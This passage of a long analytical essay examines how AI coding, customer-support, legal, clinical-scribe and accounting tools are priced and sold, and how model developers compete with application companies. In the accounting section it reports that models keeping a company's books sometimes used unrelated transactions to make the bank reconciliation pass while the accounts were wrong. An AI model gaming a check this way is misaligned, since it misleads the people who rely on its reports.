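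Cursor, the company that suffered most visibly from competition with a model developer, now belongs to one, SpaceX. The model menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* page lists only Grok. SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the rise partly to Cursor and partly to leasing out computing power, including a reported deal with Anthropic. SpaceX may therefore earn money when Anthropic, Cursor's main rival, grows.

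Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has stayed independent. It bought Windsurf in July 2025, days after Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and shortly after Anthropic cut off the company's access to Claude. Cognition has also trained its own coding models, starting from an open-weight model.

### What a coding task costs

Copilot cost an individual $10 a month when it went on general sale in 2022. A flat price per user works if every user costs little to serve, as they did when the tool only completed lines. Agents use far more text. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Suppose an agent reads 800,000 tokens and writes 40,000 to fix one bug. At those prices the task costs

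$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.04 \times 50 = 10$$

dollars. A developer who gives the agent ten such bugs a month costs the seller $100, so a $20 subscription would lose $80. Discounts for text that the model has already read would reduce the loss, as would a cheaper model.

Cursor ran into this problem in June 2025, when it replaced a monthly allowance of 500 requests with $20 worth of usage at the model developers' prices. It apologised and offered refunds after customers faced unexpected charges. Cognition has sold Devin's work in units of agent time, which cost $2.25 for about 15 minutes in 2025.

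Anthropic sells access both by the token and through subscriptions of $20 to $200 a month, according to Inter Capital, an investment site. This gives it an advantage over application companies that resell Claude. When a heavy user uses more than a subscription covers, Anthropic pays the cost of running the model, while an application company pays the price Anthropic charges. Cursor, one such company, could escape this disadvantage only by using its own model.

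New models can also lower the cost of a task. According to Anthropic's filing, customers' cost per task is about 40% lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. At that rate, a $10 bug fix would cost $6, but a customer who responded by giving the agent twice as many bugs would pay more in total.

### Who sells coding tools

Rojas reports Menlo Ventures' estimates, which show how quickly the developers took over. The 2025 figures for the independent companies and the whole market follow from the growth rates.

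| Annual business spending on coding tools | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | about $1 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Independent companies, led by Cursor, Cognition and Factory | about $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion |
| All coding tools | about $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion |

The independent companies nearly tripled their sales, but their share of the market fell from almost 80% to 30%. Menlo still counts Cursor as independent. Counting Cursor's last reported revenue of $2.7 billion a year as the developers' would raise their share from 70% to about 79%.

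The two groups account for the whole market, so Menlo seems to have counted Copilot elsewhere or left it out. Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying Copilot subscribers in January 2026. At list prices of $10 to $39 a month, those subscriptions would bring in $0.6 billion to $2.2 billion a year, too little to change the overall picture.

Anthropic supplied models to much of this market before its own product led it. *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (PitchBook, 2026) repeats a Menlo finding from November 2025 that Anthropic had 54% of enterprise coding. Claude Code and Codex together received less than a quarter of coding spending that year, so the 54% probably measures which models the tools ran on, including Cursor's use of Claude. Selling Claude Code directly let Anthropic compete for customers who already used its models through other companies' products.

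Anthropic is less certain to keep them. Rojas argues that once a team has built its review process and tests around one model, switching gets expensive. PitchBook's analysts agree, and expect a lead on benchmarks to fade within six to twelve months while switching costs last. But Gil wrote in 2025 that coding products didn't seem especially sticky, and developers dropped Cursor a few months later, which supports this view.

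Anthropic's results also suggest that customers watch model quality. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, slower than before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to several Claude models that users disliked, the data-retention terms for Claude Fable and OpenAI's impressive GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was still growing quickly, but the less popular models would have mattered less if switching costs fully protected it.

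### What AI does in customer support

The first AI tools for support staff made suggestions to a person, as Copilot did for programmers. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that sells business software. During their text chats with customers, an AI tool proposed replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

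Customer support agents with the AI tool resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best ones became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The researchers think the tool passed on what the best agents knew, which helps explain why those agents had little to learn from it. The rollout was not random, and the tool used a GPT-3-generation model, but the study is still better evidence than most companies' reports about their own products.

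Companies then began to let AI answer customers directly. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of its customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that requests took less than two minutes to settle, down from 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. The company was preparing to list its shares at the time, which gave it an interest in looking efficient.

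In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. The company gave up its aim of doing almost entirely without people and started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept using AI, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the change of policy.

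The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a fuller reversal. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The next month the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. It had misjudged how much work was left for people, which the number of calls a bot answers doesn't measure.

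Mistakes in customer support can also lead to legal liability and lost customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. In April 2025 Cursor's support bot invented a rule limiting customers to one device, and some cancelled their subscriptions before the company corrected the error.

### Who sells support tools

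Intercom, which has sold support software since 2011, launched Fin, an AI agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in 2023. Gil named Sierra and Decagon, two startups also founded in 2023, as the leading newcomers, and Intercom and Zendesk as incumbents adding AI to products their customers already had. Salesforce, whose software holds many companies' customer records, launched Agentforce in autumn 2024.

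Sierra announced in November 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual revenue, less than two years after its public launch. Salesforce reported about $800 million for Agentforce in early 2026, although that product also covers sales and marketing. Neither figure is current, but both are much smaller than the revenue of coding tools. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* cites Menlo's estimates that businesses spent $4 billion on AI for coding in 2025 and $630 million on AI for "customer success", which roughly means customer support.

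Salesforce also used Agentforce to support its own customers. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, partly by moving people to other work.

### Paying by outcome

Vendors of support software traditionally charged a monthly fee for each human agent. Intercom instead charged $0.99 for each enquiry that Fin resolved. Salesforce first charged $2 per conversation, resolved or not, and in May 2025 added a price of $0.10 for each action the software takes, such as looking up an order.

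Suppose a retailer gets 10,000 enquiries a month and pays its staff $5 for each one that the AI can't settle. A better model that raised the share of enquiries resolved from 68% to 75%, as Intercom's own model, Apex, did for one customer, would have these effects:

| | 68% resolved | 75% resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiries left for people | 3,200 | 2,500 |
| Cost of staff | $16,000 | $12,500 |
| AI bill at $0.99 per resolution | $6,732 | $7,425 |
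| AI bill at $2 per conversation | $20,000 | $20,000 |

If the retailer pays per resolution, the better model saves it $2,807 a month and earns Intercom $693 more. A seller that charges per conversation earns nothing extra from the improvement until the contract comes up for renewal.

Resolutions are hard to define. Intercom counts an enquiry as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. An enquiry can therefore count as resolved when the customer has given up in frustration. If a tenth of the retailer's resolutions were of that kind, it would be paying $1.10 for each enquiry actually settled, and it might also lose some of those customers. A seller paid per resolution also has a reason to make it hard for customers to reach a person. Klarna's measure of repeat enquiries is a useful check, because customers with unsolved problems often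 come back.

Sierra ties its fee to results agreed with each client, which can include persuading a subscriber not to cancel. This is harder to measure, because some of those subscribers would have stayed anyway. Decagon charges per conversation or per resolution, and has said that most of its customers choose to pay per conversation. That makes the bill easier to predict and avoids disputes over which cases the AI resolved.

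Programming has no equivalent of customer support's 99-cent resolution. Delivery enquiries are much alike, but a coding task can take minutes or days, and a change can pass every test and still not be what the team wants. This is one reason AI coding companies mostly charge for usage, so customers also pay for the agent's failed attempts.

### Why support companies train their own models

Outcome pricing gives the seller two reasons to have its own model. A higher resolution rate brings in more revenue, and the seller rather than the customer pays for the tokens. Suppose a rented model costs $0.30 per enquiry, including those the AI fails to resolve. At the retailer with 10,000 enquiries, the seller would pay $3,000 to earn $6,732, a gross margin of 55%. With its own model, at $0.10 per enquiry and a 75% resolution rate, it would pay $1,000 to earn $7,425, a margin of 87% before training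 costs.

Intercom released Apex 1.0 in March 2026 and reported that it beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on customer service tasks. Intercom chose the comparison, so the result needs some caution. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, quoted by Tunguz, argued that new software features now cost almost nothing to build and that companies using the same general model as everyone else have "no durable differentiation". Cursor trained Composer for a similar reason, but it also wanted to stop depending on a supplier that sold a rival product, which was less of a concern for Intercom.

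### Why developers dominate coding more than support

There are measured shares for coding but not for support, which Menlo's estimates group with other applications. The comparison for support therefore relies on identifying the prominent sellers, which are mainly startups and incumbent vendors. Among model developers, Google sells contact-centre software through its cloud business, and Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to many of the sellers. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a support product with a position close to that of Claude Code or Codex in coding.

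Businesses spent more than six times as much on AI for coding as on AI for customer support in 2025, and the size of the wage bill explains only part of that gap. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers with a median wage of about $133,000, which comes to roughly $225 billion a year, less than twice the $124 billion or so that customer service representatives earn. SaaStr argues that businesses buy AI first where they can measure what it achieves. That may explain why both fields took up AI early, but not why spending on coding is so much higher, because resolution rates in customer support are at least as easy to measure as a programmer's output.

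A better explanation is that coding agents are easy to install. The files are on the programmer's computer and the tools are the same in most companies, so one person can sign up with a payment card and start work. A support agent needs access to the client's orders, permission to issue refunds up to a certain amount and instructions for handling angry customers. These differ for each client, and somebody has to set them up and keep them working. Sierra and Decagon sell that service along with their software, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have to build or buy it.

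Incumbent vendors also have more control in customer support than in software engineering. GitHub has the code, the customers and the earliest product, but it can't stop Claude Code from editing files on a programmer's own machine. An AI support agent from another company may need data that Salesforce holds. In 2025 Salesforce showed it was willing to restrict such access by changing the terms of Slack, its messaging service, to stop other companies' AI tools from copying messages in bulk.

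Model developers have an additional reason to compete in coding because they are software companies themselves. They can test a coding product on their own staff every day, and a better one speeds up their research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Anthropic might therefore keep investing in Claude Code even if it earned little, whereas a customer support product wouldn't help it build its next model.

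A stronger model is worth more in coding than in routine support, where Decagon's own models already handle most of its queries. AI agents often can't resolve the rest because they lack a permission or the policy is unclear, and a more capable model wouldn't fix either problem.

These advantages may not last, because coding agents are making it cheaper to write the connections to a client's systems, which is much of what a support startup charges for. Model developers could use these agents to enter customer support with fewer engineers.

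## Law, clinical notes and accounting

Selling AI to a law firm, a hospital or an accountant takes more than a working connection to the client's systems. In these fields a licensed person usually has to sign the finished work, the files are private, and established vendors already run the case library, the patient record or the ledger. Newcomers have mostly grown by building on those systems with permission rather than replacing them.

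### Law

AI tools now search case law, compare contracts and write first drafts for a lawyer to check. Before one company buys another, for example, lawyers have to read the target's contracts for clauses that could cause trouble when ownership changes. Legora, a company founded in Stockholm in 2023, makes software for this job. According to Move the Needle's *Legora raises $550m to put AI agents to work in law firms* (2026), the software puts the relevant terms into a table, links each one to its source document and helps write the list of problems.

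Legora's larger rival is Harvey, the American company that Gil backed early. Each raised $550 million this autumn.

| | Harvey, September 2026 | Legora, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $15.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Valuation in March 2026 | $11 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Annual recurring revenue | more than $400 million | more than $200 million |
| Customers | more than 3,000 | more than 2,400 |
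| Average revenue per customer | about $133,000 | about $83,000 |

The averages are revenue divided by number of customers. Harvey's valuation is the company's own figure, as reported in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Its other figures come from *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Legora's revenue comes from *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides* (Stanciuc, 2026). Harvey had 1,300 customers in March. Its revenue roughly doubled by September, but its customer count grew slightly faster, so the average customer now pays slightly less. The new customers are probably smaller, or still trying the product in one department.

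Legora's revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million in less than 18 months, according to *Legora raises USD $550 million at USD $8.8 billion* (Bacudo, 2026). In *We just raised another $550 million*, its chief executive, Junestrand (2026), wrote that people who use Legora daily spend more than two hours a day on it, and that the company employs more lawyers than software engineers. The usage figure comes from a letter announcing a funding round and leaves out people who use the product less often. The staffing figure suggests that much of what Legora sells is help in fitting the software to a firm's work. A model developer that wanted those customers would also need people who can do that.

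Law firms and companies' legal departments both pay for these tools, but they don't benefit equally. A firm that spends ten hours on a memo at $500 an hour earns $5,000. If AI cuts the time to six hours, the firm earns $3,000, unless it charges a fixed fee or finds other work for the lawyer. A company's own legal department loses no revenue when it finishes a memo sooner, and it can ask its outside lawyers to charge less for work that AI has shortened.

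Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, reported $788 million in revenue from its legal division for the third quarter, 9% more than a year earlier (Thomson Reuters, 2026). At that rate, the division earns about $3.2 billion a year, roughly five times what the startups Harvey and Legora earn together, though most of it isn't for AI. Investors had feared worse in February, when the company's shares fell by about 16% in a day after Anthropic released a legal plugin for Claude. The startups are growing much faster, but they don't yet seem to be taking revenue from Thomson Reuters.

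Thomson Reuters acquired part of its AI business by buying the startup Casetext for $650 million in 2023. Casetext, founded in 2013, had used its own legal research library and early access to GPT-4 to build an assistant called CoCounsel. LLRX's *Is Better Case Law Data Fueling a Legal Research Boom?* reports that Thomson Reuters cited the library and the early access as key to Casetext's success. Thomson Reuters now uses the CoCounsel name for its AI products for lawyers and accountants.

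LexisNexis, the other large library, sells its own assistant, Protégé, but in June 2025 it also agreed to make its case law and citation checker available inside a competitor, Harvey. The venture arm of LexisNexis's parent company, RELX, had already invested in Harvey. Harvey had reportedly tried to buy a library of its own, vLex, which the legal software company Clio later acquired for $1 billion.

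Access to a library of legal sources seems to make AI tools more accurate but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks, some with vLex's assistant, some with OpenAI's o1-preview and some without AI. Both tools made the students more productive on most of the tasks, but o1-preview introduced more invented material. Students using vLex's tool, which looks up sources before it answers, made about as many such errors as students working without AI. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to the research assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling in 2024. The assistants gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Newer models would do better, but a lawyer still answers to the court for every citation.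 In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had made up.

### Who owns the summaries

US court opinions are not copyrighted, so a startup can copy them. Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in what its editors add. For each point of law in an opinion, they write a headnote, a summary of 800 characters or less where possible, and link it to the passage it comes from. The appeals court's ruling against ROSS Intelligence depended on these headnotes.

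ROSS, founded by three University of Toronto students, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explained how the program learned to choose them:

1. ROSS hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 memos.
2. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, marked "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant".
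3. The writers based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes.
4. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

ROSS's training examples therefore reproduced both the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage settles which point.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and the lawsuit alone was enough to close ROSS, a small competitor, the next year, long before any court had decided whether it had infringed. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld a lower court's finding of infringement. It held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that the copying was not fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission, because ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete directly with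 it. ROSS had advertised against Westlaw by name, and some law firms had switched.

The ruling binds only courts in the Third Circuit and leaves a lot open. ROSS's program only returned existing passages, and according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in pending lawsuits almost immediately. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* notes that the lower court had made the same distinction in 2025. The finding of infringement covers 2,243 headnotes, those where the memo's question closely followed the headnote and clearly differed from the opinion. ROSS never argued that Westlaw's index of legal topics was unoriginal, so the appeals court didn't decide whether it was.

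Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong even on the narrow question because it misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force because, by the opinion's own account, Westlaw's editors generally have to follow the language of the decisions they summarize and describe the law accurately, which leaves them little room for variation. Several newer legal technology companies had also taken ROSS's side in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), so at least some potential entrants saw the case as a threat to their own work.

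I think the ruling will keep fewer companies out of legal research than it would have in 2020, because a language model can now write new summaries directly from the opinions. If each of ten million opinions takes 5,000 tokens to read and summarise, the total of 50 billion tokens would cost about $6,500 at Menlo's average price for open-weight models and $35,000 at its average for closed ones. Checking the summaries would cost much more. A newcomer would also need a complete collection to know which decisions later courts have overruled, and LLRX points out that some decisions appear neither on free websites nor in printed reports.

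### Legal tools from model developers

Model developers have entered law, although Madrona expected them to avoid work that involves legal liability and private data. Anthropic has been releasing tools for lawyers since January 2026, and Google expanded its legal product in August. Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI released Astra for Law, which combines GPT-6 Astra with an index of US cases, statutes and regulations. (Reuters' parent company, Thomson Reuters, competes with these developers.) OpenAI first offered the product to selected law firms. By 17 November all ChatGPT Enterprise customers could request access, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026).

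AI developers have obtained legal data partly through companies they compete with. In May, Anthropic released more than 20 connectors to legal products, and LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters was among the companies that linked their data to Claude. OpenAI announced 26 plugins from legal vendors, though Ambrogi's *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (2026) found that the announcement named only four vendors: Harvey, Legora, Thomson Reuters and iManage, which stores law firms' documents. OpenAI also advertises that Astra for Law ranked first on a test named after Harvey.

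These companies all have reason to cooperate for now. A lawyer who works in ChatGPT may never open Westlaw unless it is available there. But each connection makes it easier for the lawyer to treat ChatGPT as the main product and Westlaw as one of several sources behind it. Thomson Reuters has hedged by releasing its own model, Thomson 1.0, trained on its legal content and built on open-source technology. Harvey has done something similar with Tenet, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

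The free alternative has improved too. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) describes how Claude can search CourtListener, the non-profit Free Law Project's database of court opinions and federal court filings, and check citations against it. Free Law Project has since added connections to ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's legal product. A small firm can therefore search real case law through a general assistant while paying only for the assistant. It doesn't get Westlaw's headnotes, but it may not need them for many questions.

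*Harvey's strategic evolution* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, April 2026) interprets Harvey as trying to become the platform on which legal work runs, rather than a legal chatbot. That would be a sensible response to Astra for Law, because a law firm can replace a chatbot much more easily than a platform.

### Clinical notes

Doctors write a note after nearly every visit to record what happened and justify the bill. An AI scribe listens to the conversation, with the patient's consent, and drafts the note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Hospitals and clinics usually pay a subscription for each clinician.

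Abridge, a startup founded by a cardiologist in 2018, and Microsoft are the best-known sellers of AI scribes. Microsoft bought Nuance, the maker of Dragon dictation software, for nearly $20 billion in 2022 and now sells its scribe as part of Dragon Copilot. Menlo Ventures estimated that American health providers spent $600 million on AI scribes in 2025, and put Microsoft's share at 33%, Abridge's at 30% and that of Ambience, another startup, at 13%. Investors valued Abridge at $5.3 billion in June 2025.

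Researchers have tested these tools more carefully than most AI products for professionals.

| Study (all 2025) | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | 238 doctors at UCLA, randomly assigned for two months to Microsoft's scribe, Nabla's scribe or neither | Time spent on notes fell 9.5% more with Nabla than without a scribe; Microsoft's 1.7% was not statistically significant |
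| Afshar and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* | 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin got Abridge at randomly staggered dates over 24 weeks | Work exhaustion fell; clinicians spent about half an hour less a day on documentation |
| Olson and colleagues, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden* | 263 clinicians in six health systems, surveyed before and after 30 days, with no comparison group | Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% |

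The UCLA figures are averages over all visits, but doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of theirs. If the whole saving came from those visits, the tool cut the time spent on them by about 32% (9.5% ÷ 0.295). Even that generous estimate is below the 50% saving a task needs to count toward β. Doctors may also have chosen the visits where a scribe would help most, in which case the saving on an average visit would be smaller.

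The savings in routine use also look small. Tierney and colleagues (2025) reported that 7,260 doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California had used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits and saved nearly 16,000 hours, or about 22 seconds per visit. Doctors still like the tools, and the Wisconsin trial is fair evidence that they make the work less exhausting. But participants in all of these studies knew whether they had a scribe, which can affect how they report feeling.

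A hospital also gains if fuller notes support higher bills. Riverside Health in Virginia reported that doctors' billable work rose by 11% after it adopted Abridge. Some of the increase may come from care that doctors had delivered but not recorded, and some from generous coding. Insurers pay in either case, so they have reason to check bills more closely.

### What the record system controls

An AI scribe is of little use unless its notes end up in the patient's record. Epic, whose software stores those records, supplied about 42% of American acute-care hospitals, with 55% of their beds, at the end of 2024, according to the research firm KLAS. Epic also decides how closely other companies' tools can fit into the screens doctors use. In 2023 it made Abridge the first member of a partner programme that allowed close integration, which helped Abridge sell to large hospital systems.

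In August 2025 Epic announced that it would sell its own scribe, built with Microsoft's speech technology. Abridge now depends on Epic while competing with it, much as Cursor depended on Anthropic. Cursor could train a new model, but a hospital won't change its record system to suit a scribe. Microsoft is better protected because it earns money from Dragon Copilot and also supplies Epic.

Suppose, using invented prices, that Abridge costs a hospital $2,000 a year per doctor and Epic offers a slightly worse scribe for $800. A hospital with 1,000 doctors would save $1.2 million a year by choosing Epic and would have one fewer supplier to manage. Abridge's scribe would have to be worth at least that much more to the hospital each year. Abridge has responded to this kind of price competition by adding other features, such as checking, while the patient is still in the room, whether an insurer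 will approve a treatment.

US law prohibits record vendors from blocking the exchange of health information without a good reason, but it doesn't require Epic to display a rival's button as prominently as its own. Particle Health, which collects patient records for other companies, sued Epic in 2024, accusing it of using its position to shut out competition. In September 2025 a judge let part of the case go ahead.

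The doctor who signs a clinical note is responsible for it, and the hospital is responsible for the recording of the visit. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that the company had used Abridge to record visits without consent and that the notes falsely stated that patients had agreed. A startup can promise to share the costs of such a lawsuit, but a hospital may still prefer a large supplier that it expects to still be in business when the case ends.

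OpenAI and Anthropic both launched healthcare products in January 2026 for tasks such as finding medical evidence and drafting letters to insurers. Neither company launched its products mainly to record patient visits. In the market for clinical notes, their models matter more as components that other companies can build into their own products.

### Accounting

More of the work is easy to check in accounting than in law or medicine, because the books have to balance and match the bank statement. AI sorts transactions, matches invoices to payments, drafts tax returns and finds unusual entries for an auditor to examine.

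AI agents are still far from reliable at accounting. The best score on APEX-Accounting (2026), Mercor's accounting test, is 61.8%, so a firm couldn't send an agent's work to a client without having someone review it. Tests made of separate tasks may also overstate agents' reliability, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's and carry over any mistakes.

*Can LLMs Do Accounting?* (2025), from the accounting software startup Penrose, tested several models by having them keep a real software company's books for twelve months and comparing the results with a human accountant's. The best models, Claude 4 and Grok 4, were more than 95% accurate in the first months, but some balances were more than 15% out by the end of the year. Errors of only 1.2% a month would compound to about 15% over a year. When the books didn't match the bank statement, models sometimes used unrelated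 transactions to fill the gap, so the check passed even though the accounts were wrong. These models are old now, but a better model would still need an accountant or a second program to look for entries made only to satisfy the check.

AI has had better results in accounting. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used an AI accounting product. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, and firms finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. The tools weren't assigned at random, so some of the 55% difference probably reflects which accountants choose to use AI.

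Entrants have taken different routes into the field:

- Basis sells agents to accounting firms, which keep the clients and sign the work. It raised $100 million at a valuation of about $1.15 billion in February 2026.
- Rillet and Campfire want to replace the ledger itself, mostly for growing companies that have not yet installed a large system.
- Bench did small businesses' bookkeeping for them, with its own software and staff. It closed without warning in December 2024, and thousands of customers lost access to their books until another company bought it days later.

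Bench's customers had depended on it for both software and records, so its closure gives other businesses a reason to prefer a supplier that works inside QuickBooks or Xero, where the books remain if the startup fails. Intuit, which owns QuickBooks, added its own AI agents in July 2025. Like Epic, it has its customers' records and can sell its own version of what startups offer. Intuit's hold on its customers is weaker, though, because a small business can export its accounts and change software far more easily than a hospital can change its record system.

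Thomson Reuters also sells tax and audit software. Its revenue from tax, audit and accounting firms was $276 million in the third quarter, up 11%. It recently launched a new version of CoCounsel for these firms.

The large accounting firms are customers, competitors and gatekeepers for AI startups. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC have all built AI platforms for their own staff, and a startup can't easily offer an audit without a licensed firm to sign it, although simple bookkeeping needs no licence in the United States. The large firms also have the money and reputation to recover from mistakes. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund the Australian government part of its fee for a A$440,000 report that included invented references. The report was consulting work rather than accounting, but a similar mistake might have put a startup with one big client out of business.

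Model developers have mostly entered accounting by working with these companies instead of competing with them. Deloitte announced in October 2025 that it would give Claude to its 470,000 staff. A month later Intuit agreed to pay OpenAI more than $100 million to use its models and to offer Intuit's products inside ChatGPT. Anthropic also has a finance plugin that prepares journal entries and reconciles accounts. OpenAI went furthest in December 2025, when it took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT firms and rebuilds their work around AI. If those firms do well, OpenAI will earn money from accounting without selling an accounting product.

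### The three fields compared

| | Law | Clinical notes | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the data | Opinions are free to copy; Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis own the summaries; clients' files stay with the firm | The hospital holds the records, but Epic or another record vendor controls how tools connect to them | The business owns its books and can usually export them from the ledger |
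| Liability | The lawyer answers to the court and the client | The doctor signs the note; the hospital answers for consent and billing | A licensed accountant signs an audit; simple bookkeeping needs no licence |
| Incumbents' strength | High in research, lower in drafting and contract review | Very high, and rising since Epic announced its own scribe | High for small firms' ledgers and for large audits; lower for routine work inside accounting firms |
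| Model developers' presence | Direct: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell legal tools | Mostly indirect, apart from Microsoft; general healthcare assistants since January 2026 | Mostly indirect, through large firms, Intuit and OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings |
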